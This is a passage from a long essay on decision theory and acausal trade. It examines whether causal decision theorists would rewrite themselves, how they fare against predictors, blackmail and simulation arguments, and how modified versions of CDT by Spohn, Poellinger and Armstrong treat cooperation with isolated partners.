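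B has some reason to expect strong reasoners to act on the argument for returning gifts. Those who recognise the problem early enough will want to commit to returning gifts, and more capable reasoners are more likely to recognise it. But the same ability lets them calculate a weak partner's act quickly, perhaps before they have thought about commitment. B would have to know whether A thinks about commitment before calculating B's act, and B can't work that out from a general understanding of A's decision theory.

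Because B sees nothing that A does, A can't show B its source code or prove that it will return the gift, but it also can't mislead B by pretending to be fair. B has to estimate the chance that A will return the gift from what it can infer about strong reasoners in general, including many whose designs it couldn't understand. If B has more to gain, a much lower chance is enough to justify giving. If A's gift were worth 30 to B instead of 3, B should give as long as more than one strong reasoner in thirty would return the gift.

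## Would a causal reasoner turn itself into a trader?

A causal decision theorist keeps her unit because giving it has no effect on her partner. But rewriting herself can have effects that giving the unit does not. If a predictor will examine A next week, how A changes itself today affects what the predictor will find. So an agent that follows CDT may have good reason to become one that makes deals CDT would refuse.

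Oesterheld imagines a player who learns one morning that a powerful being will copy her atom by atom that night. The next day she and her nineteen copies will play the twenty-person donation game, with payouts a thousand times larger than before. The being leaves her a manual on using self-hypnosis to commit to an act. If she ignores it, all twenty defect and she gets $5,000. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating before she is copied, every copy inherits the commitment and she gets $38,000, so CDT recommends reading the manual. After the copying, hypnosis would change only her own choice, so CDT recommends not reading it.

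*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which such a commitment costs $300,000. For that price, the player can sign a contract to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The penalty is larger than the $1,000 she would gain from the second box, so after signing she takes only one. A causal reasoner signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, because she can then expect about $700,000 instead of about $1,000. If the forecast already exists, she doesn't sign. An evidential reasoner never needs the contract, because she takes one box anyway.

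Causal theorists concede that it can be rational to bind oneself to taking one box before the prediction is made. Schwarz agrees in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* but denies that the player later makes a rational decision to take one box. In Schwarz's view, by then she is no longer making a decision and carries out her plan like an automaton.

### Three partners and one rewrite

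Suppose A follows CDT and can rewrite itself once, at time 1. At time 3 it will play a separate donation game with each of three partners. Each partner gives if and only if it predicts that A will give to it, and each prediction is right with probability 0.9. The partners differ in how they learn about A:

- P1 scanned A at time 0 and relies on that scan.
- P2 will scan A at time 2.
- P3 is beyond all causal contact and relies on general knowledge of how agents like A reason.

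If A writes "give to P2" into its code, P2 will scan an agent that gives, so A expects 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 from that game. If A leaves its code alone, P2 will scan an agent that keeps, and A expects 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Writing the instruction therefore raises A's expected payoff by 1.4.

"Give to P1" is a bad instruction by the same method of scoring. P1 already has its scan, so A holds the probability that P1 gives fixed, and the instruction only makes A lose a unit. The same is true of P3, which nothing A does can reach. A therefore designs a successor that gives to P2 and refuses P1 and P3. The table gives the expected results for this successor and for two other agents, if the partners predict each of them with the same accuracy:

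| Agent | Game with P1 | Game with P2 | Game with P3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The successor that CDT designs | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| An agent that was always going to give to all three | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

A doesn't think it can get 5.1 by copying the agent in the last row. P1 and P3 have probably predicted that A will refuse, so A expects 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 from giving to either of them. A therefore expects a successor that gave to everyone to end with 1.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is less than A would get by not rewriting itself.

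P2 scans A, which is a form of contact, so P2 is not strictly a partner in acausal trade. Even if the two never exchange another signal, CDT recommends the deal only because of that scan. Acausal trade is about partners like P3. A has no reason to build a trader for P3, because the rewrite wouldn't affect it, even if P3 started thinking about A a million years later.

### Does the successor end up following FDT?

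*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works out which general rule CDT would have an agent adopt. The rule is the "Son of X" commitment described earlier, with CDT as X, so the agent judges the effects of all its later acts from the standpoint of the time it rewrote itself. For example, the agent pays in counterfactual mugging, but only if Omega bases its prediction on the agent after the commitment.

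*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* makes the bold claim that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. That is plausible for an agent that expects others to predict or copy it. Whether the agent would then follow FDT is a separate question.

One argument that it would starts with a causal reasoner that wants as many paperclips as possible and is choosing a successor. FDT agents do better than other agents against predictors, so an FDT successor would gather more resources and make more paperclips. The causal reasoner should therefore choose FDT.

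This argument assumes that choosing an FDT successor changes what every predictor expects. It would change what P2 expects, but not what P1 expects, because P1 made its scan earlier. From the causal reasoner's point of view, an FDT successor and the successor in the table do equally well with P2, but the FDT successor also wastes a unit on P1 and another on P3. The causal reasoner would choose FDT only if writing the exceptions into the code were too difficult or expensive.

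The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* describes the dividing line using Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it and inferred what the successor would do. Any agents the successor builds will keep the same dividing line, because they judge every act from the moment of the original rewrite. So the lineage doesn't gradually drift towards FDT.

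A causal reasoner should also rewrite itself early. If A had waited until after time 2, it could not have affected P2's scan either. It could not have affected P3's prediction however early it acted. An evidential reasoner at time 1 may build a successor that gives to all three, because its choice of successor can also be evidence about what P1 and P3 have predicted.

Soares and Fallenstein attribute the difficulty to a change in CDT's standard of success. CDT recommends that an agent about to be copied become a cooperator, but it no longer recommends this once the copy exists, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed and the copy would make the same choice.

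Even a commitment aimed only at future predictors carries a risk. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what a player would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the player would have taken both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to consider this game less fair or more far-fetched than the original.

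The same could happen to A. Suppose a share *k* of future scanners give to A if and only if A would give in return. The rest want nothing back and give only to agents that would refuse such a deal. If all the scans are accurate, committing to give is worth 2*k* and not committing is worth 3(1 − *k*), so A should commit if *k* is above 0.6. A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while demons who punish them are rare. This seems right about human life, and makes the commitment a good bet there. But the reply depends on the agent's surroundings, so it can't show that the commitment is good for every causal reasoner.

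### Retro-blackmail

The successor's indifference to old scans could cost it far more if P1 were making a threat instead of offering a gift. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call retro-blackmail. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy computer program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each, unless the program pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He dislikes risk, so he releases the virus only if he is confident the program will pay.

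The program knows all this. After the researcher has taken the code, but before he decides, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows this too, and has to predict from the old code whether the program will rewrite itself.

A program that would reliably take this chance would be safe, because the researcher would see from the original code that it was going to make itself unable to pay, and he wouldn't release the virus. But a program following CDT reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, which its own choice can't affect. Let *b* be its probability that he releases the virus. It expects to lose 150*b* million dollars if it rewrites itself and 100*b* million if it doesn't. So it leaves itself able to pay, the researcher predicts this, and he releases the virus.

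If the program is certain that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it expects the rewrite to cost it $50 million. An earlier rewrite would not have helped either, if the researcher works from the code the program began with. From the moment the program exists, CDT recommends that it treat that code's behaviour as independent of anything it does.

If the researcher has not yet stolen the code, however, CDT recommends the rewrite, because it affects what he will read. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that one can't rely on an agent built on CDT to correct its own decision theory.

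A committed causal theorist need not be persuaded, because she already accepts that an agent can do badly by treating a past prediction as fixed. She can say that the program was doomed once the researcher had read code of that kind. But she will find it harder to claim that self-modification makes the dispute with FDT unimportant in practice, because the program can change itself, understands the threat, and would still pay to stay as it is.

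### Paying to avoid a choice

A causal reasoner may also restrict itself after the only relevant prediction has been made. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can't make his choice less predictable by choosing at random.

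Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy neither box, the first box or the second. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. CDT therefore values the box more likely to contain money at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and the buyer buys it. But the box he buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, which has probability 0.25, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential reasoner avoids this loss by buying neither box.

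In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself to a plan for Tuesday, so on Monday he can only forecast what he will do. Like any onlooker, he forecasts that he will buy and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He is now certain to lose money, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

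A causal theorist might object that a good enough reasoner would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents from the better box after paying for it, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. If the buyer has a coin to toss, the seller can watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses it, which gives him a causal reason not to toss it.

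Another defence is that the buyer's point of view changes between Monday and Tuesday, as a Newcomb player's does when she would pay to bind herself before the prediction but takes both boxes after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the Newcomb player loses her influence over the boxes in between. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before either day. His assessment changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. This is a serious problem for CDT, and more troubling than the taunt that one-boxers are rich, because the buyer hands over money he was free to keep.

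But it doesn't give him a reason to trade with isolated partners. Suppose he *could* rewrite himself on Monday. Sunday's prediction would already be fixed, so CDT would recommend committing to buy whichever box seemed more likely to contain money. He would save the $0.20 but lose $0.25 on average. He would commit to buying nothing only if he could rewrite himself before the seller made her prediction.

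In the donation game with P3, A's earlier and later selves agree. At time 1, A forecasts that it will keep its unit and that P3 will give with probability 0.1, so it expects a payoff of 0.3. Binding itself to give would lower this to −0.7. Unlike the buyer, who regrets his purchase as soon as he has made it because he then expects the box to be empty, A never regrets keeping its unit, however confident it becomes about what P3 has done. It therefore wouldn't pay anything to have that choice taken away.

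### Committing before the world branches

In one case, a causal reasoner's commitment can reach agents who are later isolated from each other. Under the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches that no longer interact. Oesterheld observes that this creates near-copies of every agent. If an agent commits itself today, its versions in all later branches inherit the commitment.

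Suppose a quantum event is about to split A's world in two. A's two later versions will come to care about different causes, which A now values equally. Each version will care about its cause in both branches, and will be able to act in its own branch to give up 1 unit of progress on its own cause and add 3 units to the other's. Without a commitment, each version will keep its unit, because it can't influence the other. If A commits before the split to giving, that one act causes both gifts, and each cause ends up 2 units ahead. CDT therefore recommends the commitment, and the two versions carry out an exchange although neither can contact the other.

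Oesterheld claims only that a weaker version of his argument for cooperation seems to apply to causal decision theorists in this way. This version depends on the many-worlds interpretation, which 10% to 50% of physicists accept, according to tentative polls he cites. It also covers only agents who come into being after the commitment. Versions of A in branches that split off earlier may be making the same commitment, but A's commitment doesn't cause theirs, so under CDT they are in the same position as P3. Oesterheld explicitly excludes other humans and extraterrestrials in distant parts of the universe.

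The commitment might also extend to some other people, such as A's neighbours. If a neighbour learns of it before the split, her later versions will remember it in every branch. A's version in one branch and the neighbour's in another could then keep an ordinary agreement that the two made before they became isolated.

A causal reasoner gains mostly poor trading partners in this way. Just after a split, A's versions have almost the same values, so they have little to exchange. They may have more to offer each other after thirty years of separate experience, but an agent that cares only about its present values would rather prevent that divergence than plan for it. It could use the same opportunity to bind all its later versions to the values it has now. The agents who differ most from A live in branches that separated long before A existed, or in galaxies that never shared a past with it,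 and A's commitments cannot affect them.

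## The causal reasoner who may be a simulation

Committing early doesn't help a causal reasoner, A, if it can never affect its partner, B. But A might be mistaken about where it is. Suppose B runs a program that simulates A's reasoning accurately enough to reach the same decision, and B gives if and only if the simulation gives. The simulation runs on B's computer, so its decision affects B. If A can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, CDT may recommend giving, without A having to rewrite itself first.

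Let *p* be A's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, giving causes B to give, which is worth 3 to the original. If A is the original, giving loses 1 and has no effect on B. The expected advantage of giving over keeping is therefore

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

A causal reasoner gives if *p* is above a quarter. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, giving raises her expected payoff by 1. An evidential reasoner calculates an advantage of 2, because her decision is evidence about what both instances do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the causal reasoner can influence either her own payment or the prediction, but not both.

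The argument began as a defence of taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson suggested that a player facing a perfect predictor can't know whether she is real or a simulation in the predictor's mind. Radford Neal gave a similar argument in 2006. If the player thinks the two equally likely, one-boxing is better under CDT by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and any credence above 1/1,001 that she is a simulation favours one-boxing.

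### Telling the two apart

If A finds out that it is the original, it keeps its unit. The simulation must therefore have the same kind of evidence as A, although B has never observed A or its surroundings. B would have to invent many details, such as what A remembers of its breakfast. If B invents breakfasts in the proportions in which they occur among real agents like A, any particular breakfast is as likely in a simulation as in real life, so remembering it gives A no evidence about whether it is simulated. But a simulation that uses little compute might leave out details that A could check.

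A difference that is irrelevant to the decision can defeat the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can tell from her shoes which one she is, so CDT recommends defecting no matter how similarly they reason.

A causal reasoner may also want to look for such clues. Suppose *p* is 1/2 and A could take a reliable test. If the test shows that A is the original, A keeps and saves 1. If it shows that A is the simulation, A gives, as it would have done anyway. The test is therefore worth 0.5 to A, but B would then be giving to an agent that keeps. If B foresees this, it may ignore any simulation that takes the test. In that case, taking the test would lose B's gift of 3 if A is the simulation and save only 1 if A is the original, so A has a causal reason not to take it.

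### What the simulation wants

B's gift doesn't benefit the simulation, which may stop running as soon as it decides, so the argument works only if the simulation cares about the original's payoff. When a commenter raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson replied that, by assumption, the player still aims to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

This is a natural assumption if A wants more art or less suffering in the world, since the original and the simulation then want the same thing. It is much less natural if A wants pleasant experiences for itself, because A then has no reason to give if it is the simulation and loses a unit by giving if it is the original. For cases between these two, suppose the simulation values each unit the original gains at *k* units of its own. At *p* = 1/2, the expected gain from giving is (3*k* − 1)/2, so A gives if *k*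 is above a third. Many agents who trade across a large universe would meet this condition, since they mostly care about what happens in places they will never visit.

### Forecasts without a simulation

B might predict A without simulating it. Aaronson tried to rule this out by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A player could base her choice on anything she liked, such as the number of letters in the name of her summer camp. Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor would therefore have to know everything she might base it on, and so would contain a copy of her.

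A commenter replied that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on only a small part of the player's brain. Another commenter doubted that people have enough computing power to make a choice depend on just anything. These objections seem right. A player could let her choice depend on an old memory, but most players don't, and a predictor can do well by assuming they won't.

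The first commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only need to check whether the player had heard of it and accepted it. This is a serious problem for trade between isolated agents, because B is likely to know little about A except how it reasons. If B can infer that A will give because A accepts the simulation argument, B does not need to run a simulation. But if A realises this, it no longer has reason to think it may be a simulation, and it keeps. The argument works only if A expects B to run simulations often enough. A partner like FairBot, which searches for a proof about A's behaviour, gives A no reason to think it may be a simulation.

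Cooper and colleagues suggest that A should perhaps identify with a prediction even if B doesn't literally simulate A. On this view, if something acts exactly as A does, A should treat it as a copy, whatever it is made of. They generalise this into a rule that weights each part of A's environment by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in A's policy. In the donation game, suppose each percentage point added to A's probability of giving adds *s* points to B's. With these weights, CDT recommends giving if *s* is above a third, the same threshold as EDT.

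The rule removes most of what might make the argument appealing to a causal theorist. A simulation on B's computer is a real part of the world, and A can have evidence that it exists. But if B makes its forecast by general reasoning, the forecast contains no one wondering whether she is simulated. A's credence in "being" the forecast then only restates how closely B's act depends on A's, and a causal theorist already refuses to act on noncausal dependence.

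### Counting simulations

If A is sure that B runs exactly one simulation, and can't tell which instance it is, a natural value for *p* is 1/2. Choosing a credence is harder if A doesn't know whether B runs a simulation. Suppose B tosses a coin. On tails, B simulates A and copies the simulation's choice, and on heads, B gives or keeps at random. B's act then matches A's 75% of the time.

The problem has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, with the simulation in place of Beauty's second waking. A "halfer" says that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, since she was certain to wake either way, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. In A's case, this makes *p* equal to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A "thirder" follows the self-indication assumption (SIA), on which an agent's credence in being in a position is proportional to the number of agents it expects to be in that position.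 Under SIA, A is equally likely to be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation after tails, so *p* is 1/3.

A causal halfer is therefore indifferent, while a causal thirder gives and expects to gain 4 × 1/3 − 1 = 1/3. Judged before the toss, giving is the better policy by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, which supports the thirder. The table shows the results when B simulates A with probability *m* and otherwise acts at random. Judged in advance, giving is better if *m* is above 1/3.

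| Decision theory and credence rule | A gives if *m* is above |
|---|---|
| CDT, thirder | 1/3 |
| CDT, halfer | 1/2 |
| EDT, thirder | 1/5 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/3 |

Two of the pairings, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, match the policy that is best in advance. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study general versions of both in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). An evidential thirder gives too readily because she double-counts the extra instance, as *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains. Beauty double-counted her second waking in the same way.

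A causal halfer makes the opposite mistake, and a bookmaker can exploit it. Suppose he offers Beauty a bet before the experiment that wins $15 on tails and loses $13 on heads, then a bet at each waking that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. She gives each outcome a credence of a half and counts only the present bet, so she accepts every time. In total, she loses $2 on heads and $3 on tails.

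Under SIA, A could become confident that it is a simulation merely by imagining a partner that runs many of them. This is not enough to justify giving, because adding simulations also lowers the chance that B copies any particular one. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B runs 1,000 simulations and copies one chosen at random, and a 99% chance that B ignores A. A then expects ten simulations for every original, so *p* is 10/11. But each simulation has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one B copies. The advantage of giving is 10/11 × 3/1,000 − 1/11, or about −0.09, so A keeps.

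Under SIA, Beauty thinks on the evening before the experiment that tails has a probability of a half, yet she knows that she will put it at two-thirds when she wakes. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* objects that SIA lets an agent know in advance which way her probability will move. The post also objects that a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, lets a decision change the probability of past events. A causal theorist can adopt SIA because it leads to good policies, but then she is choosing her beliefs for their results. To use the argument as it stands, she must also think that SIA is right about where she is.

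### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a puzzle in 1997 that shows how CDT and SIA work together. A driver will pass two identical exits on his way home. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

Because the exits look the same, the driver has to use one probability of continuing, *c*, at both. He leaves at the second exit with probability *c*(1 − *c*) and passes both with probability *c*², so his expected payoff is

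4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*².

This is highest at *c* = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this policy and reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two-thirds of the time. SIA therefore gives him credence 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. CDT compares his two acts while holding fixed what he does at the other exit:

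- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. Together these give 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his policy. A halfer would put the probability that he is at the first exit at 2/3. Leaving would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a causal halfer would drive on, abandoning the policy he thought best at the start.

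A and its simulation are in much the same position as the driver at his two exits. Tewolde and colleagues treat agents who act both in simulations and in the real world as having imperfect recall, meaning they lack information they once had, because the real instance generally has no access to what the simulated one knew.

### Why good policies survive and bad ones can too

Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this result in 2016. In environments where an agent responds only to what it currently observes and remembers nothing earlier, CDT with SIA permits every optimal updateless policy. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result for problems like the driver's.

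To see why, suppose an agent slightly raises its probability of giving. The effect on the policy's expected value is the sum of the effects at every point where the agent might be choosing, each weighted by how often the agent expects to be there. SIA uses the same weights, scaled to add up to 1. CDT with SIA therefore favours a different act exactly when a small shift towards it would improve the policy. If the policy is already the best one, no shift would improve it, so CDT with SIA favours no change.

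The converse fails because a policy that no small change improves can still be far from the best. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. He should always continue. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he is sure that he is at the first. Leaving now is worth 1, whereas continuing takes him to the second exit, where he expects to leave and get 0. So he leaves, and CDT gives him no reason to change his policy. An updateless agent compares whole policies and continues.

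A trader can get stuck in the same way. Suppose B runs three simulations of A and gives if at least two of them give. If A expects every other instance to keep, she keeps too, because one simulation's gift wouldn't change B's response. Always keeping is therefore stable, and it leaves A with 0. Giving about 94% of the time, with each instance randomising separately, is also stable and has an expected payoff of about 2.03. Always giving is not stable. If A expects every other instance to give, then as a simulation she can't change B's response, and as the original she loses 1 by giving. A causal reasoner who can't randomise therefore keeps, although always giving would have left her with 2.

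Oesterheld and Conitzer stated in 2022 that CDT with SIA permits a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would improve it, to a first approximation. Cooper and colleagues extend this to environments that respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways. They acknowledge that the version of CDT they use works badly for agents who can't randomise. It can also fail when a small change in policy causes a sudden change in the environment's response. They prove that in some problems of this kind, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to CDT.

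### How far the argument reaches

Unlike self-modification, the simulation argument can give a causal reasoner a reason to trade with a partner whose information about it is old, or who has never been in contact with it. If P1 scanned A before A could rewrite itself, and now runs the scan to find out how A will choose, A may be that simulation. The same is true if P3 works out A's design from general knowledge and runs it. A partner too weak to run A can't offer such a deal, so the argument doesn't apply to the weaker party in "agent simulates predictor".

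B still needs its own reason to give. If B is also a causal reasoner, it has one only if it thinks it might be a simulation that A is running. But if A runs a faithful simulation of B, and that simulation runs a faithful simulation of A, and so on, neither computation finishes. The agents could avoid this if each gave 5% of the time without running a simulation, which would end the nesting after about twenty levels on average. They would still have to arrive at this arrangement independently.

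A causal reasoner can't make deals that rest purely on correlation. Suppose A and B are exact copies on distant planets, neither simulates the other, and A doesn't know which of the two it is. This uncertainty gives A no causal reason to give. Whichever copy it is, it wants a high payoff for that copy, so giving loses 1 by its own standards and doesn't change what the other copy does. A simulation has a causal reason to give only because it wants the original to do well. If the isolated copies both wanted the same one of them to do well, they would share a goal and have nothing to trade.

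Cooper and colleagues apply their method to twins in an example where Dorothea and Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora decides twice because a drug erases her memory in between. Dorothea's beliefs about how Theodora's choices depend on her own fit a model in which Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and usually follows the majority. Under SIA, Dorothea then has credence 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations, and CDT permits her best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time. But the model only reproduces the correlation between their choices. If Theodora runs no simulations, Dorothea has no ordinary evidence that she might be one, and the real Theodora is trying to shorten her own sentence.

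When the argument works, the exchange is still "acausal trade" in the broad sense, because the original A and B never interact. It also fits Treutlein's narrower use of the term, for agents who simulate each other. But A's reason for giving is causal, because A may be a simulation on B's computer, where its decision determines what B does. EDT and FDT can recommend giving to a reliable predictor even if A is certain that it is the original, whereas CDT recommends it only if A is unsure.

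## Versions of causal decision theory that take one box

The simulation argument keeps causal decision theory unchanged and changes only A's beliefs about where it is. Several philosophers have instead changed the theory. Their versions still evaluate options by their effects, or by what would happen if the agent took them, but they use a different causal model, interpret "would" differently, or evaluate something other than a single act. Nearly all of these versions recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ on whether A should trade with a partner it has never been in contact with.

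Suppose B is an exact copy of A that arose independently on a distant planet, so nothing about A has ever affected B. Under ordinary CDT, the value of giving is 3*p* − 1 and the value of keeping is 3*p*, so A keeps.

### Spohn's common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) gave up the two-boxing he had defended since 1976, but he still calls himself a causal decision theorist. He draws decision problems as graphs in which an arrow between two variables means that the second causally depends on the first. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads into the player's act, because she is about to choose it herself, and no arrow connects the act to the forecast, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

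Spohn adds a variable for the player's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead her to form an intention. This variable causes her act, but it can have other effects, such as a facial expression that reveals her intention. If the decision situation also influences the forecast, it is a common cause of the forecast and the act.

To find the best act, Spohn removes the decision variable from the graph and draws an arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, including those that came before the act. He then removes every arrow into the act. The new arrow from act to forecast, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", reflects their common cause, not backward causation. In this graph, taking one box maximises expected utility.

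Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who intends, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and a brain scanner checks for the intention. By noon the scan is over and the person has no reason to drink, so someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so a rational person decides to drink and does so at noon without reconsidering.

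Spohn counts only some correlations. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he recommends smoking. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person will neither want to smoke nor do it. Eells also looked for a common cause in Newcomb's problem, but he placed it earlier, among the causes of the decision. The player's self-knowledge then screens off the act from the forecast, so the player takes both boxes.

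One objection is that the player may first hear of the game when she is already standing in front of the boxes, so her decision comes too late to influence the forecast. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her. In the same way, people are sure that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. Spohn concedes that this answer may be the weak part of his account.

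Treutlein lists Spohn's theory among the variants of CDT that recommend cooperating with an identical agent, and Spohn says in *Dependency Equilibria* that mutual cooperation can be fully rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But Spohn's 2012 rules support this only if the two decisions are causally connected. If B arose independently, A keeps, because A's decision causes only A's act and there is no shadow arrow to B. A also keeps if something in the distant past influenced both decisions, because Spohn cuts the arrow from it to A's act.

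If someone made B by copying A after A was already committed, one commitment causes both acts, so giving scores 2 and keeping scores 0. For the same reason, A can give to a partner who scanned A long ago, which an ordinary causal reasoner would refuse to do. Spohn's theory can therefore support trade with partners who are out of contact now, but only if some causal path once led from A's commitment to them.

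### Poellinger's links of knowledge

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also favours taking one box, but objects that on Spohn's account the player seems to discover what she was always going to do instead of deciding. In his dissertation, Poellinger adds that if the shadow arrow stands for a common cause, and that cause is the decision situation itself, this leads to a regress, because the decision situation contains the same graph again.

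He instead adds a second kind of link, which he calls an epistemic contour. It has no direction, and it connects two variables so that the value of either fixes the value of the other. A contour might connect "lightning" in an everyday description of a storm with "electrostatic discharge" in a scientific one. When an agent intervenes on a variable, she cuts the causal arrows leading into it but leaves its contours in place.

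In Newcomb's problem, a contour connects the player's act to the forecast, and an arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. If she sets her act to "one box", the contour sets the forecast to match, and the opaque box contains the million. If she sets it to "both boxes", the opaque box is empty.

Poellinger uses the same pattern for two like-minded prisoners. In his version they serve one month each if both stay silent and three if both confess, so both should stay silent. In the donation game, a contour likewise connects A's act to B's, so giving scores 2 and keeping scores 0. Because the contour needs no causal history, A gives even to a copy that arose independently.

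The theory depends on which correlations should be treated as contours. Poellinger excludes typical medical cases such as the smoking lesion, where research might find a true common cause and a free choice would cut that cause's influence on the act. He also defines contours as exact one-to-one relations, so the theory must be extended to handle near copies or predictors who sometimes err.

The model also can't represent A and B as agents who each set their own act independently. Poellinger notes that it becomes inconsistent if two interventions set the ends of a contour to values that don't match. This is harmless if their acts really can't differ, as with exact, deterministic copies. With other partners, the model assumes the dependence that a causal theorist denies.

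### Learning which arrows to draw

Armstrong's *ACDT* has the agent learn from experience whether to add extra links. Like an ordinary causal reasoner, the agent cuts the arrows leading into its decision. It then considers adding arrows *from* its decision to any other part of the graph, works out which graph predicts best, and chooses the act with the best effects in that graph. ACDT does not specify what an extra arrow represents.

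After playing Newcomb's problem a few times and trying both options, the agent finds that a graph with an arrow from its choice to the forecast predicts better than one without it, so it takes one box. In XOR Blackmail, it can eventually learn that its decision affects whether it receives a letter about termites but not whether there are termites. It then refuses to pay. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it learns that they always make the same choice, so it cooperates.

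Suppose A has credence *c* in the graph with an arrow from its act to B's, and otherwise thinks B's act is independent of its own. Giving gains 2 under the first graph and loses 1 under the second, so if A weighs the graphs by their probability, it gives when *c* is above a third. Experience with nearby copies could raise *c* quickly. If A starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the arrow, and the two acts would match only half the time without it, each matching round doubles the odds in favour of the arrow. After nine matching rounds, *c* is about 0.34.

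A would have to vary its choices to learn this, because two agents who always keep also match without any arrow between them. But if A varies its choices by tossing a coin, its copy will toss a separate coin and their choices will no longer reliably match. If A instead varies its choices for its usual reasons, it could mistake a hidden cause of those reasons, such as a lesion, for an effect of the choice.

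An agent with an isolated partner has no rounds to learn from. Armstrong compares this to a Newcomb problem in which the player never sees the money and never finds out whether the predictor exists. An ACDT agent would first have to get used to predictors it can test, then trust arguments about cases it can't. Whether it ever gives to B depends on how it generalises, and Armstrong accepts that some people will see its reluctance as an advantage. He also suggests giving the agent suitable prior beliefs about similar algorithms, but then those beliefs, rather than its experience, would lead it to trade.

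### Reading "would" differently

Early causal theorists often wrote their formula with conditionals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, states the version that Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used. An agent should choose the act *d* that maximises

Σ P(*d* □→ *x*) × V(*x*),

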